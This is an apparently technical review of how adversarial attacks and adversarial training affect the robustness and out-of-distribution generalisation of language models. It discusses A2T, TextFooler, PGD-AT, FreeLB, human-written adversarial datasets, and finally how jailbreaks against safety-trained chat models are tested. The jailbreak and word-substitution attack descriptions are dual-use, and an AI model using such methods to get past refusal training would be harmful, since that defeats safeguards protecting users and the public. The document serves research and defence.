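Here filtering reduced clean accuracy by 22% of its original value, accuracy on changed questions by 20%, and OOD accuracy by 35%. Relative to clean accuracy, it therefore damaged generalisation to new sources but left resistance to changed wording about the same. Part of the damage may come from having so little training data. Gokhale and colleagues could have measured that part by training a model on a random 10% of the questions, but they ran no such control for either language task.

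Adding sources gives better evidence that the two properties can be separated. Training BERT on five more question-answering datasets raised OOD accuracy by almost ten points, with gains on all six collections, but raised clean accuracy and accuracy on reworded questions by less than 1.5 points each. Augmentation made the attack need 12% more queries, about the same increase as from adding sources, but slightly lowered OOD accuracy.

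### Training size and the correlation for digits

Gokhale and colleagues did control for the amount of data in a third experiment, on images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on 10% to 100% of 10,000 images, chosen either at random or by filtering. At equal sizes, random images gave better OOD accuracy than filtered ones, so having less data doesn't fully explain the harm from filtering.

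The researchers also ran ten attacks on these networks. As the training set grew, OOD accuracy and accuracy under attack rose together, which they take as clear evidence that the two properties are positively correlated. But they produced the correlation by varying the amount of data, and more data could improve both scores for separate reasons, just as children's reading and running both improve with age.

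The measure of robustness is also a problem, because it averages accuracy under attacks of increasing strength and so partly reflects clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues used attack success rate instead and found that more training images barely changed how well networks resisted regular attacks. To link robustness and generalisation, an experiment would have to show that they still rise and fall together when the amount of data is held constant.

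### Adversarial training on altered texts

None of these four methods was designed to resist attacks on text. *Adversarial training* is, because it makes an attack part of the training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, developed a version called A2T, which works as follows:

1. Train the model on the original texts for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data.
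2. Attack the current model until there are adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set.
3. Add these examples, with their original labels, and train for another epoch.
4. Attack again, since the model's errors have changed, and repeat for three epochs in all.

The training minimises the average of

L(x, y) + α × L(x′, y)

where L is the loss, x′ the adversarial version of text x, and α the weight of the adversarial part, here 1. A program generates x′ in A2T, but people can also write such examples.

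Attacks on text are slow, so Yoo and Qi built a faster one, A2T, to use in training. A2T ranks all the words at once by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change to each word's vector would raise the loss, while TextFooler ranks them by deleting one word at a time. A2T attacked 1,000 film reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. It takes its replacement words from a table of synonyms, while a variant, A2T-MLM, takes them from a language model trained to fill in blanks.

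BERT and RoBERTa were trained on four datasets, three times each, and tested on data from another source. MR contains short film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

| Model, training set and test set | Ordinary training (%) | A2T (%) | A2T-MLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb to Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 |
| BERT, MR to Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 |
| BERT, Yelp to IMDb | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 |
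| BERT, SNLI to MultiNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb to Yelp | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 |
| RoBERTa, MR to Yelp | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp to IMDb | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI to MultiNLI | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 |

Yoo and Qi correctly report that A2T improved cross-domain accuracy in six of the eight cases, but the average change is +0.01 points. Five of the six gains are under half a point, and the one large loss cancels the gains. If A2T had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing improvements in at least six of eight cases.

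A2T training made models much harder to attack but left their accuracy on new sources about the same, which is good evidence that robustness and generalisation are separate properties. The A2T attack succeeded on 42.9% of IMDb reviews against ordinary BERT and on 12.7% after A2T training. The training also helped against attacks it hadn't used. On the same reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0%, and that of the word-substitution attack PSO fell from 43.8% to 16.5%.

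A2T-MLM also made models harder to attack in most cases, but it lowered accuracy on the new source in seven of eight cases, by 2.1 points on average. This is probably because a model trained to fill in blanks suggests words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits in "a ___ film" as well as "wonderful" does. If one replaces the other, the text keeps a label that no longer applies, and the classifier learns to ignore words that matter. This would also inflate the classifier's measured robustness if nobody checked whether the attacks were valid.

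Attacks succeeded less often than after ordinary training in 59 of 64 comparisons, which covered four attacks from earlier papers, four datasets, two models and both versions of the training (A2T and A2T-MLM). The exceptions include BERT trained on Yelp, where TextFooler succeeded on 55.9% of reviews after ordinary training, 57.9% after A2T and 67.7% after A2T-MLM. Both versions lowered the success rate of PSO on the same dataset.

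Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on saved adversarial examples that had fooled ordinary BERT. It classified 94% of TextFooler's saved IMDb examples correctly, but TextFooler still succeeded on 66% of reviews when it attacked the A2T-trained model directly. The saved examples therefore make the training look far more effective than it was. Ordinary BERT scores 0% on them because they were chosen for having fooled it, so a fairer baseline would be a second ordinary BERT trained from different random starting values.

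### Adversarial training on altered embeddings

The other kind of adversarial training adds a small change δ to each word's embedding instead of searching for words. Embeddings can change gradually, so a few gradient steps are enough to find a δ that raises the loss. The resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any text.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two kinds. They used two versions of embedding training, where e is the original embedding and f(e) the model's output:

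PGD-AT: L(f(e), y) + L(f(e + δ), y)

LDS: L(f(e), y) + L(f(e), f(e + δ))

PGD-AT teaches the model to give the right label despite the change. LDS teaches it to give the same output with and without the change, whether or not that output is right. Training with either method took about 160 minutes on IMDb, compared with 79 for ordinary training and 1,600 for A2T.

The team also tried two forms of data augmentation. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill them in. They fine-tuned BERT with each method on IMDb or MR, tested it on Yelp as OOD data, and ran four word-substitution attacks. The table shows success rates averaged over the four attacks.

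| Training | IMDb: attack success (%) | IMDb: clean accuracy (%) | IMDb to Yelp (%) | MR: attack success (%) | MR: clean accuracy (%) | MR to Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 63.8 | 93.49 | 91.24 | 62.0 | 85.27 | 87.06 |
| SSMBA | 61.0 | 93.49 | 91.17 | 60.3 | 85.24 | 87.72 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 93.44 | 91.50 | 56.5 | 84.96 | 87.77 |
| A2T (text) | 59.5 | 92.59 | 89.97 | 56.1 | 83.58 | 83.62 |
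| A2T-MLM (text) | 49.2 | 92.70 | 89.15 | 57.2 | 83.90 | 81.79 |
| BERT-Attack (text) | 52.6 | 92.63 | 90.04 | 56.1 | 84.61 | 80.41 |
| LDS (embeddings) | 71.4 | 93.24 | 92.09 | 61.5 | 86.49 | 81.80 |
| PGD-AT (embeddings) | 66.2 | 93.80 | 92.11 | 60.5 | 86.59 | 88.16 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on altered text gives the most robustness and training on altered embeddings gives the best generalisation. For IMDb, robustness and generalisation changed in opposite directions. All three text methods made the attacks less successful but lowered accuracy on Yelp, while both embedding methods raised accuracy on Yelp but made the attacks more successful.

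But back-translation produced the most robust IMDb model and slightly improved its accuracy on Yelp, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. LDS raised clean accuracy on MR by more than a point but cut accuracy on Yelp by more than five points, so embedding training doesn't reliably improve accuracy on data from new sources.

The results for A2T also conflict with those of Yoo and Qi. When BERT was trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, A2T raised accuracy by 0.37 points in their experiments but lowered it by 1.27 in this study. Ordinary BERT trained on MR also scored differently on Yelp, with 90.60% in the earlier study and 87.06% in this one. Differences in set-up can therefore affect accuracy more than many of the training methods do, and gains of under a point should carry little weight.

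The averages also hide how strongly the effect of training depends on the attack. On IMDb, PGD-AT cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7% and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. Testing only with the A2T attack would have made PGD-AT look like a good defence. This may be because the A2T attack picks words by their gradient, and PGD-AT trains the model against changes in the direction of that gradient. The training might make the gradient less useful for finding errors without removing the errors themselves, which TextFooler finds by deleting words instead.

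### The same training on a larger model

*FreeLB*, another form of embedding training, gave similarly uneven results on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model from 2024. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used FreeLB as a baseline for its own defence. The models were trained on four question-answering and fact-checking datasets. The last two rows of the table are OOD tests.

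| Test set | Unaltered, no defence (%) | Unaltered, FreeLB (%) | Under attack, no defence (%) | Under attack, FreeLB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA (several steps of reasoning) | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| AeroEngQA (aerospace engineering, OOD) | 49.0 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
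| CPIQA (climate science, OOD) | 45.0 | 48.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |

FreeLB raised accuracy on all six unaltered test sets. Under attack, it helped a great deal on two of them but lowered accuracy by 26 points on CSQA, where it had added six points on unaltered questions. On the aerospace questions, it added 13.5 points without the attack and almost nothing under it. There are only 80 of these questions, so the 13.5-point gain is less than two standard errors from zero. The HotpotQA figures are suspect because the undefended model scored higher under attack than without it, and an attack that searches for errors shouldn't raise a model's accuracy.

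Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that FreeLB's results vary because it trains on small continuous changes to the embeddings, while the attacks replace whole words and characters. If so, the results depend on how closely the embedding changes resemble the attack, and robustness to one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

### A defence that declines to answer

Their own defence combines three versions of the model. The first refuses to answer if the probabilities for the first word of its answer are too spread out, a sign of uncertainty. The second was trained to state whether it is sure. The third removes the strongest shared pattern from the model's internal representation of the text. A small network then chooses one version's output based on 31 features, such as word count and confidence.

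The paper reports large gains under attack, in and out of distribution. But it counts accuracy only on the questions that the system answered, and under attack it refused most of them. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered gives the percentage of all questions with a correct answer:

| Test set, under attack | Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Refused (%) | Correct out of all questions (%) | Undefended model, correct out of all questions (%) |
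|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.4 | 81.1 | 16.9 | 24.5 |
| HotpotQA | 79.9 | 90.0 | 8.0 | 51.0 |
| CSQA | 87.2 | 86.5 | 11.8 | 48.0 |
| SIQA | 94.1 | 96.8 | 3.0 | 40.6 |
| AeroEngQA (OOD) | 85.0 | 62.0 | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| CPIQA (OOD) | 84.1 | 79.1 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

The defended system gives fewer correct answers than the undefended model on every test set, but it also gives far fewer wrong ones, which may be what an operator wants. It refused at most 22% of unaltered questions from the four training datasets, so it seems to recognise altered text rather than refuse everything. This is a real defence, but it makes the system less robust as defined here, because robustness means keeping correct answers.

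The OOD result is harder to interpret. Accuracy on unaltered aerospace and climate questions rose from 49% and 45% to over 90%, but the paper doesn't report how many of these questions the system refused. The system may have handled unfamiliar subjects better, or it may have answered only the easy questions. The published attack success rates don't show which, and the climate figure is inconsistent with the refusal rate. The system refused 79.1% of the attacked climate questions, so at most 20.9% could have received a wrong answer, yet the reported success rate is 25.9%.

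### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers one theoretical explanation for why adversarial training improves performance on new data in some cases and harms it in others. The paper analyses a linear classifier with two input features. The core feature always agrees with the label. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training examples but in only half of the test examples, so a classifier that relies on it will do worse on the test.

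Researchers train one classifier on the original data, shift every training example slightly in the direction that makes this classifier perform worse, and train a second classifier on the shifted data. If the second does better than the first on the test, the adversarial examples have reduced its reliance on a spurious feature.

A simplified calculation shows how this can go either way. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let each feature cluster around +μ when it points to one label and −μ when it points to the other. A larger μ makes the feature easier to read. Multiply each feature by the label and average over the training examples, and the result is the feature's signal:

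core signal = μ₁

spurious signal = (2ζ − 1) × μ₂

An attack that may change every feature by up to ε lowers both signals by ε. With ε = 0.25, three cases give different results:

| Case | Core signal | Spurious signal |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.75, features equally easy (μ₁ = μ₂ = 1) | 1.00 to 0.75 (−25%) | 0.50 to 0.25 (−50%) |
| ζ = 0.95, spurious feature easier (μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2) | 1.00 to 0.75 (−25%) | 1.80 to 1.55 (−14%) |
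| ζ = 0.95, core feature easier (μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1) | 2.00 to 1.75 (−13%) | 0.90 to 0.65 (−28%) |

In the first and third cases, the spurious feature loses proportionally more, so the second classifier should rely on it less. In the second case, the core feature loses proportionally more, so the classifier should rely more on the spurious one. This matches what Wang and colleagues derive from the full model. When attacks limit the change to each feature, adversarial examples can improve accuracy on the shifted test if the spurious link is moderate or the core feature is easier to read. They lower accuracy if the spurious feature is both easy to read and almost always right. Attacks that limit the total change instead gave no consistent improvement.

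In the earlier review-site example, a mark such as "8/10" is easy for a classifier to read and almost always agrees with the label. Adversarial training on those reviews might therefore make the classifier rely more on the mark. It would then be harder to attack by changing a review's wording, but less accurate on reviews without marks.

That is only an extrapolation. Wang and colleagues' predictions held on simulated data with two numbers per example, but they point out that it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to read in real data. The change from film reviews to Yelp also differs from a single cue ceasing to work. The theory can explain why the effect of adversarial training has no fixed sign, but it can't yet predict the sign for a given pair of text datasets.

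### Training on a related dataset first

Adding question-answering datasets raised OOD accuracy without much effect on robustness. Transfer learning, which trains a model on related data before the target data, can make it less robust. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) studied ten models that detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They trained each model on 12,000 texts from one dataset and then on 600 from another, and compared it with a model trained only on the 600. Attack success rates were higher with transfer learning in 88 of 120 comparisons, often alongside higher accuracy.

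The accuracy in this study is clean accuracy on the second dataset, so the results bear on whether a more accurate model is harder to attack, and not on generalisation to new sources. They are most useful for comparing attacks. In the following cases, the models trained on hate speech before gender bias:

| Model | Clean accuracy | A2T success rate | TextFooler success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.780 to 0.808 | 0.254 to 0.330 | 0.667 to 0.641 |
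| BERT | 0.768 to 0.792 | 0.254 to 0.354 | 0.618 to 0.716 |
| BERT-large | 0.743 to 0.805 | 0.336 to 0.275 | 0.635 to 0.708 |

All three models became more accurate. The earlier training made GPT-2 large easier to attack with A2T but harder to attack with TextFooler, and it had the opposite effect on BERT-large.

The fall in TextFooler's success against GPT-2 large could be due to chance. If each rate was measured on the full test set of 1,000 texts, the fall is about one standard error. Both changes for BERT-large are more than two and a half standard errors, so those results are better evidence that a single change in training can help against one attack and hurt against another.

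Turbal and colleagues report that the earlier training harmed larger models less, but not consistently. Attack success rates rose in all twelve comparisons for RoBERTa and in eight of twelve for RoBERTa-large, yet RoBERTa-large also had the biggest average increase on any dataset, 33.5% on political bias. For the three largest models, the team trained only a small set of added parameters, so size isn't the only difference between the models.

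They also tried adversarial training in this setting. They trained BERT on the three datasets one after another, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. After the final stage, A2T succeeded less often on the last dataset than it did without adversarial training (26.4% against 33.1%), and clean accuracy was two points lower. On the first dataset, A2T succeeded more often with adversarial training than without it (25.3% against 21.6%).

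## Training on examples people wrote to fool a model

Automatic adversarial training covers only the kinds of change its designers programmed, such as swapping synonyms. People can write about anything in a passage, so researchers have also paid them to write training examples that a model gets wrong. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, a person writes an example and gives its correct answer, and a model then answers it. The example succeeds if the model is wrong and other people confirm the writer's answer.

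*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example. A writer received a passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged ones, and had to write a sentence that contradicts it. The writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model labelled this "entailment", while two of three checkers chose "contradiction". The check is important because writers usually earn a bonus for each model error and can easily get one by submitting a wrongly labelled example.

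Writers see the model's answers as they work, so the choice of model affects what they write. If they find gaps in what it has learned about the task, training on their examples should help other models too, perhaps even on data from new sources. But the training may help with little except similar trick questions if the writers find only errors specific to that model.

### Beat the AI

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions that would fool three reading-comprehension models trained on SQuAD. In order of increasing strength, the models were BiDAF (based on LSTMs), BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The writers asked questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. A question fooled the model if the model's answer had an F1 overlap of 40% or less with the writer's. This happened in 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44%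 against RoBERTa.

This produced 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per model. The team then trained new copies of all three models on each training set and, for comparison, on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. They tested every trained model on every test set. They also used two outside collections: DROP, whose makers had put BiDAF in the loop, and Natural Questions, whose makers had used no model. These are the F1 scores for BERT and RoBERTa:

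| Model and training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| BERT, against BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT, against BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT, against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
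| RoBERTa, ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa, against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa, against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa, against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa scored 41.0 on questions written to fool it when it was trained on other questions of that kind, and 39.9 when it was trained on questions written to fool the weakest model. With ten training runs for each, a gap that small could be noise. Training on ordinary questions gave only 22.1. Most of what the models learned from the questions written to fool a model therefore wasn't specific to the model being fooled.

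A likely reason is that all three sets differ from SQuAD in the same way. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. A model trained on any of the three has to rely less on matching words.

On ordinary questions, however, RoBERTa's SQuAD score fell steadily from 82.8 to 72.1 as the model in the loop got stronger. On Natural Questions, training on the set written against BiDAF worked slightly better than training on SQuAD, and training on the set written against RoBERTa worked slightly worse. The large gains on outside data were on DROP, which people also wrote to beat a model. Bartolo and colleagues chose training settings using part of DROP and part of Natural Questions, so neither is a fully unseen source.

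Adding the full SQuAD training set to the adversarial questions eliminated the drop in SQuAD performance and preserved the gains on adversarial questions. BiDAF was the exception to most of these results. Training on any of the adversarial sets alone cut its SQuAD score from 54.3 to about 20, and the model did poorly on every adversarial test.

### Questions that beat only one copy of a model

Some questions exploited quirks that the model had picked up by chance in training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data from different random starting values. The original copy scored 5.9 on the test questions written to fool it, and the retrained copies averaged 26.7. Adding questions written against RoBERTa to the training data raised the average to 45.9. About half of the 40-point improvement therefore came from retraining the model from new starting values, and the rest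 came from the added questions.

The amount of data alone can't explain the second half. Training RoBERTa on the full set of almost 88,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, rather than 10,000, raised its score on this test only from 22.1 to 26.7.

Copies of the same model also seemed to share weaknesses. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, BERT did better than RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa (54.2 vs. 52.7), while RoBERTa did better on the questions written to fool BERT (65.1 vs. 62.2).

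### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues repeated the process over three rounds, adding each round's examples to the training data. Writers tried to fool BERT-large in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, and the third added news, fiction, speech and instructions. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, but the training sets also include attempts that failed to fool the model.

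The effect of training on earlier rounds is clearest in BERT's scores. People wrote the examples in the later rounds to fool RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's scores on those rounds are low by design.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| With round 1 added | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 |
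| With all three rounds added | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 |

BERT's score on each round's test set rose most when training data from that round was added. Training on the first two rounds raised its score on the third by less than five points, to 33.4%, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

Even the gains within a round may not reflect better reading. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second round and 44.4% on the third. A version given only the writer's sentence, without the passage, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are extremely hard, but the small gaps between these scores also suggest that much of the improvement could come from learning how writers phrase true and false statements.

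On stress tests for inference models, training on the new data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the tests that benefited, but RoBERTa's scores on those changed by at most 0.6 points. Over 30% of the examples they analysed from each of the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities, so the model seems to have improved at what the people writing the examples had chosen to test.

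### A randomised comparison with ordinary questions

Different people wrote the SQuAD questions and the adversarial questions in *Beat the AI*, at different times and under different instructions, which weakens the comparison between them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this problem by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a different pretrained Transformer), and the third wrote questions without a model.

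All groups worked from the same 10,000 opening passages from Wikipedia, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay. Workers writing against a model also earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. In total, 984 workers wrote over 150,000 questions.

For every passage on which at least one question fooled BERT, the researchers counted the successful questions and built three training sets with that number of questions per passage:

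- **Fooling** contains the questions that fooled BERT.
- **Random adversarial** contains questions drawn at random from the five that a writer composed while trying to fool BERT, successful or not.
- **Ordinary** contains questions drawn at random from the group without a model.

Each set has about 11,300 questions. Comparing the last two shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing the first two shows the effect of succeeding. (The team built the same three sets for ELECTRA.)

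They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set, then tested the models on the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI* and on twelve collections from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in reading comprehension. The MRQA collections range from biomedical questions to trivia and school textbooks. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the sets built with BERT in the loop, with averages calculated from the published scores. DROP is one of the twelve but also has its own column because its makers collected it adversarially.

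| Model and training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA collections | DROP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fooling | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11.5 |
| BERT, random adversarial | 19.5 | 30.2 | 14.4 |
| BERT, ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, fooling | 32.8 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, random adversarial | 33.5 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 24.4 |
| ELECTRA, fooling | 20.6 | 29.5 | 19.9 |
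| ELECTRA, random adversarial | 24.0 | 34.5 | 21.1 |
| ELECTRA, ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 | 17.5 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool a model, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its accuracy on the adversarial sets by 8.5 points but lowered it on the MRQA collections by 5.9. If handling such questions went together with handling new sources, accuracy should have moved in the same direction on both. Among the MRQA collections, RoBERTa gained almost ten points on DROP but lost accuracy on all eleven others.

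Kaushik and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial data usually helps on other adversarial data and hurts elsewhere. All three models did worse elsewhere, but whether they improved on adversarial data depended heavily on the model. Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on questions written to fool BERT gave ELECTRA no average gain on the adversarial sets and made BERT itself slightly worse. BERT's results with these questions varied a lot between runs, so its small loss is uncertain.

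Both comparisons use fixed test sets. Nobody wrote new questions to fool the retrained models, so the adversarial columns measure resistance to transferred attacks rather than direct ones.

### Why successful questions made worse training data

Training on the random adversarial questions gave better results than training on the fooling ones in every comparison in the table. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model shapes the data more than succeeding does. Writers who saw BERT's answers learned what it was good at and avoided it. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial questions and 50 of the fooling ones. The fooling questions therefore give a model few examples about dates to train on, and it may do worse on a new source that has many.

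Labelling errors are another possible cause, because the team had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. If the marked answer is wrong, the model's answer is likely to be counted as an error, so the fooling set would contain a larger share of these questions than the rest of the data. In *Adversarial NLI*, where people confirmed every fooling example, Nie and colleagues found the reverse, that confirmed model errors were much better training data than unconfirmed examples. The tasks also differ, so this contrast doesn't establish that labelling errors were the cause.

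Mixing in ordinary data reduced the damage. The team added each set to the 23,100 Natural Questions examples used to train the original models. RoBERTa then scored 8.3 points higher on the adversarial sets when trained with random adversarial questions than with ordinary ones, and only 0.7 points lower on the MRQA collections. With the fooling questions, it still scored 5.5 points lower on the MRQA collections than with ordinary ones. Its average there was 42.2%, compared with 46.6% when trained on the original data alone.

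### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that earlier studies had run too few rounds. One round may expose only a few weaknesses and skew the data towards them. If the model trains on each round's examples, writers have to look for new weaknesses, and after many rounds the data might cover most of the task.

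Running many rounds on a full-sized dataset would have been too expensive, so the team used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Three groups of people wrote sentences that a passage either did or didn't entail. The first group wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the team trained on all earlier examples after each round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. At least three other people labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label, and the team discarded sentences without strong agreement, which left about 7,000 per group.

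For the test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same ten passages, with no model involved. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, however, the model trained on data from the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for ordinary training. The model trained on data from the fixed adversary scored between those two, and all three differences between the models were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

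Part of the advantage may be specific to RoBERTa. When trained on the three datasets, ALBERT, another Transformer, reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed adversary's data and 85.8% with the updated adversary's data. The updated adversary's data still gave the best result, but it reduced errors by about 16% relative to ordinary data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa.

The experiment also found that writers fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Adversarial examples may not have been necessary for this improvement. Hundreds of ordinary examples about each passage could also have made the model harder to fool, but the study did not have writers attack a model trained on ordinary data.

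### How the two studies fit together

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data hurt performance on non-adversarial tests, and Wallace and colleagues found that it helped. The most important difference between the studies is their test data. Wallace and colleagues used new expert sentences about the ten passages used in training, while Kaushik and colleagues used MRQA collections from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and on MultiNLI texts from unfamiliar genres, all three kinds of training data gave similar accuracy, and none made the models noticeably more accurate than the starting model. By the definitions used here, 20 rounds improved accuracy on familiar material but not generalisation to unseen distributions.

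Kaushik and colleagues' BERT sets also have far less data per passage, with about three training questions compared with roughly 700 examples in Wallace and colleagues' study. Their single round of collection resembles the early stage in which Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better. Updating the model can't fully explain why adversarial data later did better, because data written to fool a fixed model also overtook ordinary data in the end.

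Adversarial data lowered accuracy on new sources in one study and left it unchanged in the other, possibly because the models differed in their earlier training. Wallace and colleagues' models had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, whereas the models in Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison had no ordinary training examples for the task. In both question-answering studies, adding ordinary data removed or reduced the losses, at least when the adversarial set wasn't limited to questions that fooled the model.

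Wallace and colleagues hope that many rounds on many more passages would make models robust for inference in general. Their data partly supports this. The sentences written against the updated model were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and a classifier given only those sentences, without the passage, predicted the label correctly less often (69.7% against 75.4%). But the lack of any gain on HANS or MultiNLI counts against it, and only a larger experiment could show whether more passages would change that.

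### Old adversarial questions and newer models

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used only examples written by people. A collection written to fool one model becomes an ordinary test as models improve. After training on SQuAD and all three sets from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the 78.5 that people scored. Ren and colleagues found that scores on *Adversarial NLI* also closely track general ability, so a high score there is weak evidence that a current model would withstand people searching for its own errors.

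Using a language model as the writer would make many rounds cheaper, but the results above may not hold in that case. The advantage after 20 rounds came with more varied sentences, and a language model might instead repeat a few successful tricks. To test this, researchers would need a control group of ordinary examples by the same writer, as in the randomised study, and test texts from sources the writer had not used.

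## Testing safety-trained language models on unfamiliar attacks

Every text in the experiments so far had a correct answer, and a model failed if it gave a different one. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is an attack that tries to get past this training by changing how the prompt presents the request. It succeeds if the model gives the forbidden output.

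Because there is no stored label for whether an attempt succeeded, a judge, usually another language model, compares the response with the original request and decides whether it delivers what was asked for. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the measured success rate. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated judges with human experts on 300 labelled examples. The best judge, a panel of models, gave a success rate within 0.34 points of the experts' rate. A single model that answered only yes or no was off by 11.66 points, which is more than many of the differences between models in this literature.

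A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, like the classifier that labels every review "positive". Testers therefore also count refusals of harmless requests as failures. The most informative harmless requests are those that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

### New requests, new attacks and fresh searches

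"Unfamiliar" can mean three things when the task is to refuse, and each needs its own test:

- **A new request under a known attack.** The tester keeps the method of attack and changes what it asks for. A model that fails may have learned to refuse particular requests rather than a kind of harm.
- **A known request under a new family of attack.** The tester keeps the request and changes the method. A model that fails may have learned to recognise particular methods.
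- **A fresh search against the defended model.** The attacker starts after the defence is in place and uses the model's own responses to look for a prompt that works.

Tests with new requests or new attacks measure generalisation, as long as the prompts don't depend on the errors of the model being scored. A new search for prompts that make that model fail is a direct attack, so it measures robustness. The two kinds of test often overlap, because many attack methods include such a search. Running one of these methods against a model that wasn't trained on it tests both generalisation and robustness.

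To test a defence on a new family, researchers hold that family out of training:

1. Sort the known attacks into families by how they work.
2. Train the model to refuse on prompts from one or more families.
3. Test it on families that played no part in the training or in the choice of settings.
4. Repeat the training with a different family, changing nothing else, to see how much the choice of training attacks matters.
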